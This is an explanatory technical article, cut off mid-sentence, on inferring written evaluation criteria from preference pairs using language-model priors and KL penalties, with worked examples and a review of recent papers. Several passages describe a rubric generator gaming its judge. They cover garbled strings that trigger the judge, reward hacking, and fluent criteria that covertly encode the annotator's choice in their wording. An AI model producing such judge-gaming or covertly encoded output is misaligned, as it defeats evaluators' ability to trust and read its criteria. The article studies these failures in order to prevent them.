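# Language-model priors and divergence penalties on evaluation criteria inferred from preferences

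## Inferring written criteria from preferences

Evaluation criteria can be inferred from people's recorded choices between two answers to the same question. The result is a short description, in ordinary language, of what the chosen answers have in common, such as "states the refund deadline". A reader who followed it would have made the same choices. Language models now do most of this inference, and in 2025 and 2026 several research groups trained models specifically to write such descriptions. Training can produce text that predicts choices very well but means nothing to a person. The usual remedy is to penalize the trained model more the further its writing departs from what an ordinary language model would write.

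### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of two answers to one question and a record of which one an annotator, either a person or another AI system, chose. Developers use these pairs to fine-tune chatbots and to rank them. The Chatbot Arena leaderboard, for example, ranks chatbots using its visitors' choices. The record doesn't include the reason for the choice. Someone who picked the shorter answer may have liked its brevity, its tone, or a fact that the longer answer left out.

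The usual way to learn from preference pairs is to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. In the standard construction, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers attach a small output layer to a language model to convert its internal state at the end of an answer into a score r. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73 and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Developers fit the reward model by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the recorded pairs.

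The resulting score predicts choices, but the reasons for it are encoded in a neural network's weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) calls such signals opaque for this reason. If annotators favoured confident answers over true ones, a model trained on their choices may have the same bias, and nobody could detect it from a single number.

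An opaque evaluator can still be accurate. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared a leading reward model with written criteria on RewardBench 2, which tests whether an evaluator puts the better answer first. The reward model scored 86.4%, and the written criteria, applied by a small language model, scored 46.0%. But when the same two evaluators supplied the training signal for a chatbot, the one trained on written criteria did better, averaging 69.3% over twelve benchmarks, against 59.7% for the one trained on the reward model.

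### Generator and judge

Evaluation with written criteria uses two models. The generator, a language model, writes the criteria, which are statements in ordinary language of what makes an answer better or worse. The judge scores answers by those criteria. In EvoLM, the generator is given only the question and produces a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted. The judge receives the question, the rubric and one answer, and returns a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest scheme, the total is the weighted sum of the criterion scores. If a rubric puts a weight of 0.7 on "states the refund deadline" and 0.3 on "is polite", a rude answer with the right deadline scores 0.7.

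A person can read such a rubric and remove any line they object to. Separating the generator from the judge also lets developers change one without the other. Li and colleagues trained their generator with a judge of 1.7 billion parameters, then gave its rubrics to a judge of 8 billion. The larger judge scored 62.4% on RewardBench 2 with these rubrics and 39.7% with rubrics the generator wrote before training. Mistral-7B, a judge from a different family, scored slightly lower with the trained generator's rubrics than with the earlier ones (28.7% against 30.1%), so criteria fitted to one judge do not suit every other judge.

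Preference pairs allow a direct test of a criterion: the judge evaluates both answers using the criterion, and its preference is compared with the annotator's. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that uses the correctness of the judge's prediction as the training reward. A finer measure is the criterion's predictive fit, R(c), which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge, given criterion c, assigns to the annotator's choice. R(c) is zero when the judge is certain and correct, and becomes more negative as that probability falls. A probability of one half gives −0.69.

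### How probable a text is

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the three tokens of "cites a source" probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, each conditional on the preceding text. The phrase then has a probability of 0.02, or a log-probability of −3.9. If an absurd token with a probability of 0.0001 replaces "source", the phrase's probability drops to 0.000004, or a log-probability of −12.4. One odd token can therefore make a text thousands of times less probable. Length also lowers the probability, because each additional token multiplies it by a number no greater than one.

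A language model assigns a probability to any string, including strings it would almost never write, and it can do so before anyone looks at any preferences. A frozen language model used this way is called the prior, written p. Papers on reinforcement learning usually call it the reference model.

The choice of frozen model matters because the same text has different probabilities under different models. A base model is trained only to continue text from its training corpus, while an instruction-tuned model is trained further on pairs of instructions and responses. Lambert illustrates the difference with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, while an instruction-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris. Both kinds of training use the same loss function, but instruction tuning uses different data, adds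 markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and counts only the response tokens in the loss.

To keep a generator close to a prior, one needs a number for how far apart they are. Write q for the generator's distribution over texts. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each text and averages it over one of the distributions:

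KL(q‖p) = Σ q(c) log [q(c)/p(c)]

Suppose the only two possible texts are "is concise" and "gives a source". The prior p assigns them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the generator q produces each half the time. Then the reverse KL, which averages over the generator's outputs, is KL(q‖p) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The forward KL averages over the prior instead and is KL(p‖q) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not a true distance, although researchers often call it one, because swapping the distributions can change its value.

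There are too many possible criteria to sum over, so a training program estimates the reverse KL by sampling criteria from the generator and averaging log q(c) − log p(c) over the sample.

### Criteria from a frozen model

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method for inferring criteria without training a generator. In Constitutional AI, a language model gives feedback according to a written list of principles, the constitution. The inverse method starts from the feedback and looks for the constitution of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the recorded choices as possible.

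The procedure has five steps. The program first gives a language model one preference pair at a time, with the recorded choice, and uses it to generate principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". By default, it uses two different prompts and generates several principles with each. Since many of the principles are nearly the same, the program converts them to numerical vectors and groups similar ones by k-means clustering, then keeps one at random from each group. For each remaining principle, a model classifies every pair by whether the principle favours one answer, favours the other or does not apply. Finally, the program discards principles that do not help to reconstruct the choices and those that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

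In their hardest trial, Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in a sample from AlpacaEval, a set of human judgments on chatbot answers, so that a model's default choices would mostly be wrong. With a constitution drawn from 65 pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed choices on unseen pairs, against 27% without one. With a larger split of 324 pairs for drawing the constitution and 324 for testing it, the figures were 61% and 34%. Much of this improvement depended on the testing and filtering steps. Without them, performance fell on all the datasets compared, and the constitutions did no better than chance where the choices ran against the model's defaults.

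The procedure recovers a description that fits the preferences, but several descriptions may fit equally well. The paper notes that it cannot show that any annotator followed a given principle. Some of its constitutions for the unreversed data recommend verbose or redundant answers, though few annotators would give verbosity or redundancy as their reason for preferring an answer. A constitution of a few lines also loses detail, and the paper acknowledges that a black-box reward model may be preferable when only accuracy matters.

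No step penalises unnatural language, and none needs to, because a frozen model writes every candidate in its usual language and the later steps only choose among them. The prior therefore applies when candidates are proposed. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) follows a similar pattern for image and text models. A model drafts five candidate rubrics for each pair, a verifier checks whether each one recovers the recorded choice, and a last step merges related criteria.

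Selection cannot find a criterion that the frozen model never proposes. Findeis and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem, as their constitutions got slightly worse when they cut the proposals down to a single principle from one neutral prompt. Training the generator is a way around the limit, since it shifts the proposals towards criteria that predict the preferences.

### What training changes

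Many recent systems train the generator with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The generator writes a group of texts for each prompt, and each text receives a reward. A text's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so it is positive for texts that scored above the average and negative for those that scored below it. Each update makes the tokens of the above-average texts more probable and those of the below-average texts less probable, with a limit on how far a single step can move these probabilities. GRPO uses the group average in place of the second network that older methods train to estimate the expected reward. The standard form also includes a KL penalty for diverging from the reference model.

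A generator rewarded for predictive fit moves towards whatever criteria help the judge pick the recorded answer. Li and colleagues describe this in EvoLM, where the main part of the reward is the gap between the judge's scores for the preferred and rejected answers, so any criterion that widens the gap raises the reward. This mostly produced useful text. Labels without explanation fell from 21.9% of criteria to 0.3%, and criteria that spell out an expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For a geometry problem, the trained generator put 80% of the weight on whether the answer gives a maximum area of 144.

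Those criteria stayed legible in a run that had other constraints, including a small KL penalty and a format reward, which is a separate reward for output that a program can parse as a rubric. Without the format reward, the share of valid rubrics fell from over 85% to 23%, so predictive fit alone was not enough to maintain even the rubric format. A parser checks only the format, so it accepts a meaningless string in the right field.

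The clearest evidence of what happens to the wording comes from research on prompts. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to train a small network to write prompts of two or five tokens, rewarding the prompts' success at a task such as sentiment classification. The five-token prompts beat handwritten ones on every dataset in the main comparison. They were often ungrammatical gibberish, and they kept much of their effect when used with other language models.

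*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens. The study searched for ten-token prompts that would make a model give each of 371 answers to factual questions. A search guided only by the probability of the answer found strings that worked better than the real questions but were extremely implausible as language. The paper attributes this to the missing prior. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token strings. People would write only a tiny fraction of these, and an objective that scores only the effect does not favour that fraction. Adding a fluency term was not enough by itself, since a search with this term, started from random tokens, still produced unreadable strings. The method that did produce readable prompts started from a fluent question and accepted or rejected small edits, though its prompts elicited the answer somewhat less strongly.

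None of these experiments trained a model to write criteria, but a criterion reaches the judge as part of a prompt, so the same problem could arise. A garbled criterion may also still have meaning for the judge. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports that language models can understand some strings that look like noise to people, and can even translate them back into ordinary sentences.

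### Four criteria for one choice

In this invented example, the conflict is small enough to compute by hand. A customer asks a shop about returning a coat and gets two answers, and an annotator prefers one of them. Only four criteria are possible. The prior assigns each criterion a probability as text, and the judge reads the criterion and assigns a probability to the annotator's choice.

| | Criterion | Prior p(c) | Judge's probability of the recorded choice | Predictive fit R(c) |
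|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "answers the question directly" | 0.600 | 0.60 | −0.511 |
| B | "states the refund deadline" | 0.300 | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| C | "gives a source for each figure" | 0.099 | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| D | a garbled string that happens to trigger the judge | 0.001 | 0.99 | −0.010 |

A is the kind of criterion a language model writes first, but it predicts choices little better than a coin toss. B and C predict equally well, so only the prior separates them, by about three to one. D predicts best, but it is a garbled string that means nothing to a reader. Its prior of one in a thousand is far higher than is realistic, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

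If a frozen model drafted ten candidates, D would be among them about 1% of the time. A generator in training samples repeatedly, and at the start D would appear in about one of every 125 groups of eight. If the other seven candidates in the group are all copies of B, D's advantage is about 2.6, however small the gap in predictive fit, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The update makes D more probable, so D appears more often and is reinforced further. With predictive fit as the only reward, the best possible generator writes D every time.

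## The objective: prior plausibility plus predictive fit

A penalty for improbable text changes the outcome of the refund example. The generator's objective becomes its average predictive fit minus its reverse KL divergence from the prior:

E_q[R(c)] − KL(q‖p)

E_q is the average over the criteria that the generator writes. The garbled string D still has the best fit, but the objective now penalizes it for its prior probability of one in a thousand. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if we treat the criterion as a hidden cause of the annotator's choice.

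### The criterion as a hidden cause

Suppose that one criterion c lay behind the choice, and that each candidate had its prior probability p(c) before the choice was known. Nobody recorded c, which makes it a latent variable, the statistical term for a quantity that affects the data but does not appear in them. The judge supplies the likelihood, meaning the probability of the recorded choice if c was the criterion, which is exp(R(c)). Averaging it over the prior gives the overall probability of the choice:

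Z = Σ p(c) · exp(R(c))

For the four criteria, Z = 0.360 + 0.240 + 0.079 + 0.001 = 0.680. Bayes' rule divides each term by this total, which gives posterior probabilities of 0.53 for A, 0.35 for B, 0.12 for C and 0.001 for D.

The sum takes a minute with four candidates, but no program can compute it over every possible text. Variational inference gets round the problem by choosing a distribution q that a program can sample from, here the generator, and adjusting it until it lies close to the posterior. To find out what to adjust it towards, multiply and divide each term of the sum by q(c) and take the logarithm:

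log Z = log Σ q(c) · [p(c) · exp(R(c)) / q(c)]

The right-hand side is now the logarithm of an average over q. The logarithm's curve bends downwards, so the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Therefore

log Z ≥ Σ q(c) · [R(c) + log p(c) − log q(c)] = E_q[R(c)] − KL(q‖p)

Statisticians call log Z the log evidence and the right-hand side the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The bound is lower than log Z by exactly KL(q‖posterior). *VaME* (2026), a paper on latent reasoning in multimodal models, proves this for a bound of the same form. Raising the bound therefore moves the generator towards the posterior.

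The table gives the bound for four possible generators in the refund example, where log Z is −0.385.

| Generator | Average fit | KL from the prior | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| always writes D | −0.010 | 6.908 | −6.918 |
| always writes B | −0.223 | 1.204 | −1.427 |
| copies the prior | −0.396 | 0 | −0.396 |
| matches the posterior | −0.375 | 0.010 | −0.385 |

Writing D every time instead of B improves fit by 0.21 nats but increases divergence by 5.7 nats. The best generator hardly differs from the prior because a single choice is weak evidence. B makes that choice only a third more probable than A does.

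### The tilted prior

Training programs multiply the divergence by a penalty weight β, so the generator maximises E_q[R(c)] − β·KL(q‖p). The best generator then has a simple form. Define

q\*(c) = p(c) · exp(R(c)/β) / Z_β

where Z_β is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this definition turns the objective into

β · log Z_β − β · KL(q‖q\*)

The first term does not depend on the generator, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when q equals q\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for agents that take a series of actions, and it applies unchanged to a model that writes criteria. Researchers call q\* a tilted distribution, meaning the prior with extra weight on text that earns a high reward. At β = 1, q\* is the posterior computed above.

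Comparing two criteria shows how the terms combine:

log [q\*(c₁)/q\*(c₂)] = log [p(c₁)/p(c₂)] + [R(c₁) − R(c₂)]/β

B and C predict the choice equally well, so the last term vanishes and B stays about three times as probable as C at every value of β. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, contrast this with a method in which a copy of the model, shown one correct solution, scores the model's other solutions. Under that method, the best possible model can widen the gap in probability between two equally correct solutions, because the copy gives higher scores to solutions that resemble the example. Their work concerns models that write solutions to problems, but the comparison shows that the preserved ratio is a property of this objective that other training signals lack.

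*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), which also concerns models that produce ordinary text, gives the penalty its Bayesian reading. The paper points out that a model trained on reward alone collapses onto its highest-scoring text, even when the reward is perfect and the search exhaustive, because the objective gives no value to keeping a second good answer. The KL penalty therefore does more than protect against an imperfect reward, which is how researchers had often treated it. It supplies a target distribution, which is the prior updated with the reward as evidence.

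On this reading, training can fail because the target is wrong or because training doesn't reach it, and the two faults need different repairs. If a generator writes garbled criteria, for example, its prior may rate them too highly, or the target may be sound and the training run may have missed it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β and does not explain why, in earlier chatbot training, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

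A posterior also assigns a probability to each candidate criterion rather than selecting the single best one. Shan and Shao treat rubric-based training as Bayesian inference, in which general principles are the prior and a generator produces either samples or one fixed estimate. They describe reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring, as overfitting to a brittle fixed estimate. In the refund example, a program that kept only the most probable criterion would keep A and discard B and C, which together have nearly half the probability.

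### People in place of both models

In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2020) proposed an early form of the objective in which people supply both terms. Many rules fit a neural network's training data equally well, and which one the network applies to new cases depends on accidents of its design and training. Christiano wanted this to depend instead on human judgment of what is plausible.

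His method searches for a text z, a few pages of background information, that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log f(y | x, z)

People judge how plausible z is on its own, which gives the first term. They also predict the label y of each example x while taking z as true, and a model f learns to imitate those predictions so that the search can use them with little human effort. Each prediction concerns one example, so no one has to study the whole dataset. After the search, people use the highest-scoring z to label new cases. The scheme later became known as imitative generalization, because the models only imitate human judgments and generalizing to new cases depends on people reading z.

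In a standard example, every husky in a training set of dog photographs stands on snow. The hypotheses "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "the picture is a husky if its lower half is mostly white" then fit the data equally well. People find the first hypothesis far more plausible, so the prior plausibility term selects it, and a husky on grass gets the right label.

Evidence accumulates because the objective sums over examples. If the refund dataset had ten choices, each just like the first, the posterior would be B 0.68, C 0.22, A 0.08 and D 0.02, the same as for one choice with β = 0.1. B overtakes A, as it should, but D also becomes thirteen times as probable as it was after one choice. The penalty for a low prior stays the same as examples are added, so a string that keeps predicting the choices will eventually overcome it.

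Charlie Steiner, commenting on the proposal, raised the corresponding worry about z. A large optimised text might contain patterns that influence f but look nothing like human writing, and any test for human-like text would let some incomprehensible bits through. Christiano replied that z would stay readable because it "has no purpose other than to help a human make predictions". The model f imitates what a person would predict after reading z and never trains on the true labels, so a string that is meaningless to that person would not influence f's predictions.

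His reply depends on both a human prior in the first term and a human reader, real or imitated, in the second. If a language model is the judge, D can work, and only the prior counts against it. Christiano also had doubts about the scheme. In later comments, he expected a z good enough to compete with an ordinary network to need to be about as large as the network's weights, and he thought producing one in a form people could use looked really hard.

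### EvoLM as a worked case

In EvoLM, the method of Li and colleagues, language models fill both human roles. The base model supplies the prior over rubrics for a question x. The likelihood comes from the frozen judge J and its scores for the two answers under rubric c:

P(a⁺ preferred to a⁻ | x, c) = σ(J(x, c, a⁺) − J(x, c, a⁻))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with scores that depend on a written rubric. The joint distribution is the product of the rubric's prior probability, the probabilities of the two answers, and the likelihood of the preference. From it the paper obtains the ELBO derived above, with a penalty weight of one. The printed inequality has the log-probability of the two answers on its left-hand side, but strictly the bound applies to the log-probability of the preference given those answers. This difference does not affect the generator's training, because the answers' probabilities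 do not involve the generator.

The judge's scores lie between 0 and 1, so two scores differ by at most 1. The likelihood therefore always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and the log-likelihoods of the best and worst possible rubrics differ by exactly one nat. At β = 1, one preference pair can raise one rubric's odds against another by a factor of at most 2.7, so a generator trained to match this target would write almost the same rubrics as the base model.

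The preferences in EvoLM come from the model's own answers, without any human annotator. The training program builds pairs in three ways:

- It pairs a current answer with one the model gave 20 to 100 training steps earlier and counts the later answer as better.
- It has the model guess which question a good answer was responding to, then answer the guessed question. The new answer counts as worse.
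- It pairs an answer written with a rubric in view against one written without.

Each recipe assumes which answer is better. The first recipe's verdict is wrong whenever training has made an answer worse, and the third may favour criteria that resemble those the generator already writes. The posterior favours criteria that explain these constructed verdicts, which may not match what people would prefer.

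Qwen3-8B writes both the answers and the rubrics, with a different prompt for each job, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B is the judge. Training alternates between the two jobs in blocks of 50 steps. The model trains on answering in one block, with rubric scores as its reward, and on writing rubrics in the next, sampling eight for a question and learning from how well each one separates a pair. Because text consists of discrete tokens, gradients cannot pass back through a rubric to the generator, so training treats the likelihood as a reward and uses GRPO. The judge stays fixed, which prevents the generator and judge from developing a private vocabulary. Block length mattered little, with values from 2 to 100 steps giving chatbots that averaged between 67.9% and 69.3% on the twelve benchmarks.

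### From log-likelihood to score margin

For the actual runs, Li and colleagues replaced the log-likelihood with a different reward:

0.7 · (J(x, c, a⁺) − J(x, c, a⁻)) + 0.3 · format

The first part is the score margin. The format term is 1 if the rubric parses as a list of at least two criteria, each with a description and a positive weight, and the weights sum to roughly one. Otherwise it is 0.

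The proof of the tilted optimum doesn't depend on R(c) being a log-probability, so it still holds. The best generator is the prior multiplied by the exponential of the new reward over β, and rubrics with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities they had under the prior. The format reward multiplies the prior probability of every parseable rubric by the same factor, so it is equivalent to using a prior that favours parseable text and is otherwise unchanged.

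The objective can no longer be interpreted as a posterior given the recorded choices, because the probabilities of the two possible choices would have to sum to one. Let m be the margin. Subtracting one, so that neither value exceeds one, and then exponentiating gives exp(m − 1) for one choice and exp(−m − 1) for the other. These sum to 0.74 when m is zero and 1.14 when m is one, so the margin is not the log-probability of a choice under any model. Korbak and colleagues offer a looser interpretation that still applies. They posit a yes-or-no event, "this text is optimal", whose probability is the exponential of the reward, and condition on it. The mathematics is still Bayesian, but the evidence is a stipulation about what counts as good instead of the recorded choices.

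The change also alters which rubrics score highest when a question has several pairs. Suppose one rubric produces a gap of 0.9 on one pair and −0.5 on another, while a second rubric produces 0.15 on both. The first rubric has the higher average margin (0.20 against 0.15), but the second has the higher average log-likelihood (−0.62 against −0.66), because log-likelihood penalises a confident mistake more than it rewards a confident success. Training a generator on margins therefore does less to discourage criteria that are sometimes badly wrong.

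The last departure from the derivation is the penalty weight, which Li and colleagues set to 0.001 instead of 1. The optimal distribution therefore tilts the prior toward predictive fit much more strongly than the posterior does.

Other generators train on still coarser rewards. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, give a rubric a reward of 1 if it is valid and the judge scores the preferred answer higher, and 0 otherwise. With a KL penalty, such a reward sorts rubrics into two classes and preserves the prior's probability ratios within each. In the refund example, all four criteria lead the judge to the recorded choice, so all four would earn 1 and the best generator would be the prior itself. The reward would not reflect that B predicts better than A and D better than B.

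### The penalty as an allowance of information

The KL term can also be read as extra message length, without using Bayes' rule. Suppose criteria are encoded with a code designed for the prior, which gives probable texts short codewords. A text c then takes −log p(c) nats to encode. Texts from the generator need on average KL(q‖p) nats more than they would with a code designed for the generator. The divergence therefore measures how much information the criteria contain that the prior did not predict, and β sets the penalty per nat.

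This reading is most useful when the generator receives something that the prior does not. Call the extra input s, for example the two answers and the annotator's choice. Averaged over s, the penalty splits exactly into two parts:

average of KL(q(c | x, s) ‖ p(c | x)) = I(c; s | x) + KL(q(c | x) ‖ p(c | x))

The mutual information I(c; s | x) is the number of nats that the criterion reveals about s to someone who already knows the question. The other term compares the generator's average output for that question with the prior. Neither term can be negative, so the penalty is an upper limit on what the criterion can reveal about the answers and the verdict. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) uses the same arrangement for simulated bodies and mazes. Its default policy, which serves as the prior, lacks some of the agent's information. Without that restriction, the default policy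 could copy the agent, and the penalty would no longer measure anything. Similarly, if the prior received the labelled pair, the generator could reveal the verdict without a penalty.

A choice between two answers, however, carries at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. Suppose the prior begins half its criteria with "The answer" and half with "The response", and the generator uses the first opening when the annotator chose answer 1 and the second when the annotator chose answer 2. Every criterion would read naturally, but a judge that could decode the openings would predict every choice, raising the fit from −0.69, the value for a coin toss, to zero. At β = 1 the divergence penalty equals this gain of 0.69, so the code scores no better than guessing. At β = 0.1 the penalty falls to 0.07, and the code scores higher than guessing.

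A frozen judge can apply plain descriptions, even though it cannot learn an arbitrary code. If only the preferred answer mentions that the coat is blue, the criterion "mentions that the coat is blue" is enough to identify it. This criterion is fluent and fits the preference extremely well, but it doesn't help decide how to answer the next customer.

### Generators that receive the answers

Researchers met this problem earlier in free-text rationales, which are a model's explanations for a label. *RORA* (2024) notes that a bad rationale can score very highly by restating the label it is supposed to explain. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) had proposed a measure that credits a rationale only for relevant information beyond what the input and the label already provide.

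Some rubric generators are exposed to the same problem. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, the model that drafts a rubric receives both answers and the recorded choice, and is told to explain why the chosen answer is better. The verifier removes rubrics that contradict the recorded choice, but a rubric that just restates that choice passes. The paper describes this check as a weak safeguard. The generator in *C2* (2026) receives the same context as the judge, including the answers but not the recorded choice. It cannot leak the annotator's choice, but it can judge the answers itself and write a rubric to match. *C2* trains its judge to label each rubric helpful or misleading and to ignore the misleading ones.

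*OpenRubrics* (2025) stores each rubric with a preferred and a rejected answer, but trains its generator to reproduce the rubric from the question alone. On a new question, the generator sees no verdict that it could leak into the rubric. Liu and Wang object that this kind of training still passes on a bias, because a rubric that a teacher model writes by contrasting two answers tends to omit requirements that both answers meet or both miss, and may contain details that nobody could infer from the question. A related mismatch occurs with reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before an answer. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) observes that traces written with the correct answer in view are easier to find, but that improving them does not guarantee better traces from the question alone, even with a KL penalty tying the two together.

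The generator in EvoLM receives only the question, and the one in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which writes rubrics for emotional-support conversations, receives only the dialogue so far. The preferred answer affects these generators only through the reward, so for a new pair the mutual information term is zero by construction. The whole penalty then measures how far training has changed the criteria the generator tends to write for that kind of question.

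The restriction loosens the bound because the true posterior varies between pairs, and a question-only generator cannot vary with it. *VaME* shows that a bound of this kind is still valid. Suppose the refund question has a second pair in which both answers state the deadline but only the preferred one gives a source. The judge's probability for the recorded choice is then 0.5 under B and 0.9 under C. A generator that received the answers could favour B for the first pair and C for the second, but a question-only generator must use one distribution for both. Its best choice at β = 1 multiplies each prior probability by the geometric mean of the two likelihoods, which lowers the odds of B over C from 3.0 to 2.3. This distribution gives up some predictive fit to describe the question rather than a particular pair of answers.

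Liu and Wang tested question-only writing most directly. Their teacher model wrote a rubric from the instruction alone and scored the two answers in separate sessions. They used the recorded preference only to discard failures, keeping the 30,310 of 41,388 examples that had a valid rubric and a higher score for the preferred answer. Sampling from a prior and keeping only the successes yields the prior reweighted by success, so this is another way to reach a posterior. The generator trained on the surviving rubrics came closer to expert-written rubrics than two generators trained on contrasts between answers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of expert criteria it found with the share of its own criteria that matched, was 32.1 on chat prompts, against 23.6 for the better of the other two. The experts had also worked from the instruction alone, which favours a generator that does the same,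 and the systems differed in size and training data.

Liu and Wang then trained this generator further with the 0-or-1 reward. Average accuracy in predicting preferences rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, while agreement with the experts fell to 27.0 on chat prompts and from 46.3 to 38.1 on prompts with explicit instructions. The generator still saw no answers, so its rubrics could not have leaked the verdict. Agreement fell because a rubric gets no reward when the two answers tie, and graded qualities such as accuracy can separate answers that tie on a yes-or-no rule. These qualities displaced explicit requirements, such as writing the answer entirely in Spanish. On chat prompts, ties fell from 3.5% to 0.9% of pairs, but accuracy in predicting preferences slipped from 52.7% to 52.3% because the judge was less accurate on pairs that the graded qualities decided.

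## Choosing the model that serves as the prior

The KL penalty favours whatever the reference model would often write and has no separate definition of readable language, so the choice of reference decides what counts as a normal criterion. In the refund example, "states the refund deadline" ends up three times as probable as "gives a source for each figure" because it was three times as probable under the reference model. A reference trained on auditors' checklists might reverse that ratio, and the same preferences would then produce a generator that mostly writes criteria that require sources.

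Engineers working on speech recognition and machine translation made the same kind of choice decades ago. *Cluster Expansions and Iterative Scaling for Maximum Entropy Language Models* describes their systems as Bayesian decoders, which combined a prior over messages with a model of how messages turn into sounds or foreign text. The engineers called the prior a "language model", and it had to assign a probability to every string the decoder might propose.

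A KL penalty needs the prior probability of each token in a hypothesis, so the reference must be a model whose token probabilities the developer can read. The simplest candidate is a frozen copy of the generator's starting model, which may be a base model, an instruction-tuned model or a model already fine-tuned on rubrics. Some other methods for inferring hypotheses stated in words don't need these probabilities. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) uses as its prior whatever a language model writes after a seed prompt such as "You are designed to do regression". It draws hypotheses from this prior and weights them by how well they predict the data, without computing their prior probabilities.

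### Base and instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning makes a model's outputs more similar in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the outputs were in meaning. The final instruction-tuned version kept 34% of the base model's diversity, while versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%. The variety of word sequences, however, stayed level or rose. An instruction-tuned reference model of this kind might therefore assign high probability to twenty phrasings of "is clear and well organised" but to only a few different requirements.

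Choosing a larger model does not avoid the loss of variety that comes with instruction tuning. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compares how much stories written by base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 vary in features such as genre and location. Larger base models wrote more varied stories and larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones, so the gap grew with size. Prompts that asked for several different stories narrowed the gap but did not close it.

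The outputs a tuned model favours can be arbitrary. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on picking one of thirty numbers, and all 15 spread their choices less evenly after tuning. One base model's most likely answer was 17, with a probability of 0.178, but its tuned version chose 15 with a probability of 0.993. The base model's weights did not indicate the new favourite. Something similar may happen with criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that rubrics written by one language model are consistent with each other but differ considerably from another model's. Two equally capable reference models could therefore favour different criteria for reasons unrelated to the question.

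The evidence on stock phrases is less clear. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that the rationales models write for their answers shared more word sequences with each other after instruction tuning, in every model and on every benchmark. Vocabulary within single rationales became richer in some models and poorer in others. Criteria are short and formulaic, so overlap between texts is probably the more relevant measure.

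Developers with access to intermediate versions of a model can use one as the reference. In Olmo 3, the instruction-tuned line lost 38% of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning and another 23% during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on preference pairs. The reasoning-focused line, which learned from the outputs of only two teacher models, lost 62% at the supervised stage. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to the data. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that DPO had a much stronger effect than supervised fine-tuning in two earlier OLMo models.

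Bayesian reasoning also favors a version from before DPO. A prior should describe criteria before any preference is seen, but a model trained with DPO has already learned from preference pairs. If those pairs resemble the ones the criteria are meant to explain, the posterior counts the same evidence twice.

Some of a base model's breadth consists of bad output. On a story-writing task, Olmo 3's instruction-tuned and reasoning versions beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons. On one set of programming problems, 38% of the lost diversity was among correct programs, and the rest came from having fewer kinds of wrong program. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) adds that such a comparison mixes the effect of tuning with differences in competence, and that a judge may mark a base model down just for unformatted text. A base model used as the reference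 would spread probability over not only criteria but also forum replies, further questions and fragments of web pages. It might even give garbled strings more probability than a tuned model would, since web text contains spam and broken markup.

A developer may want the base model's range of requirements and the tuned model's wording. A single KL penalty cannot provide this, because it adds the two kinds of change together. Let z stand for what a criterion requires and c for the text that expresses it. If each text expresses one requirement, then

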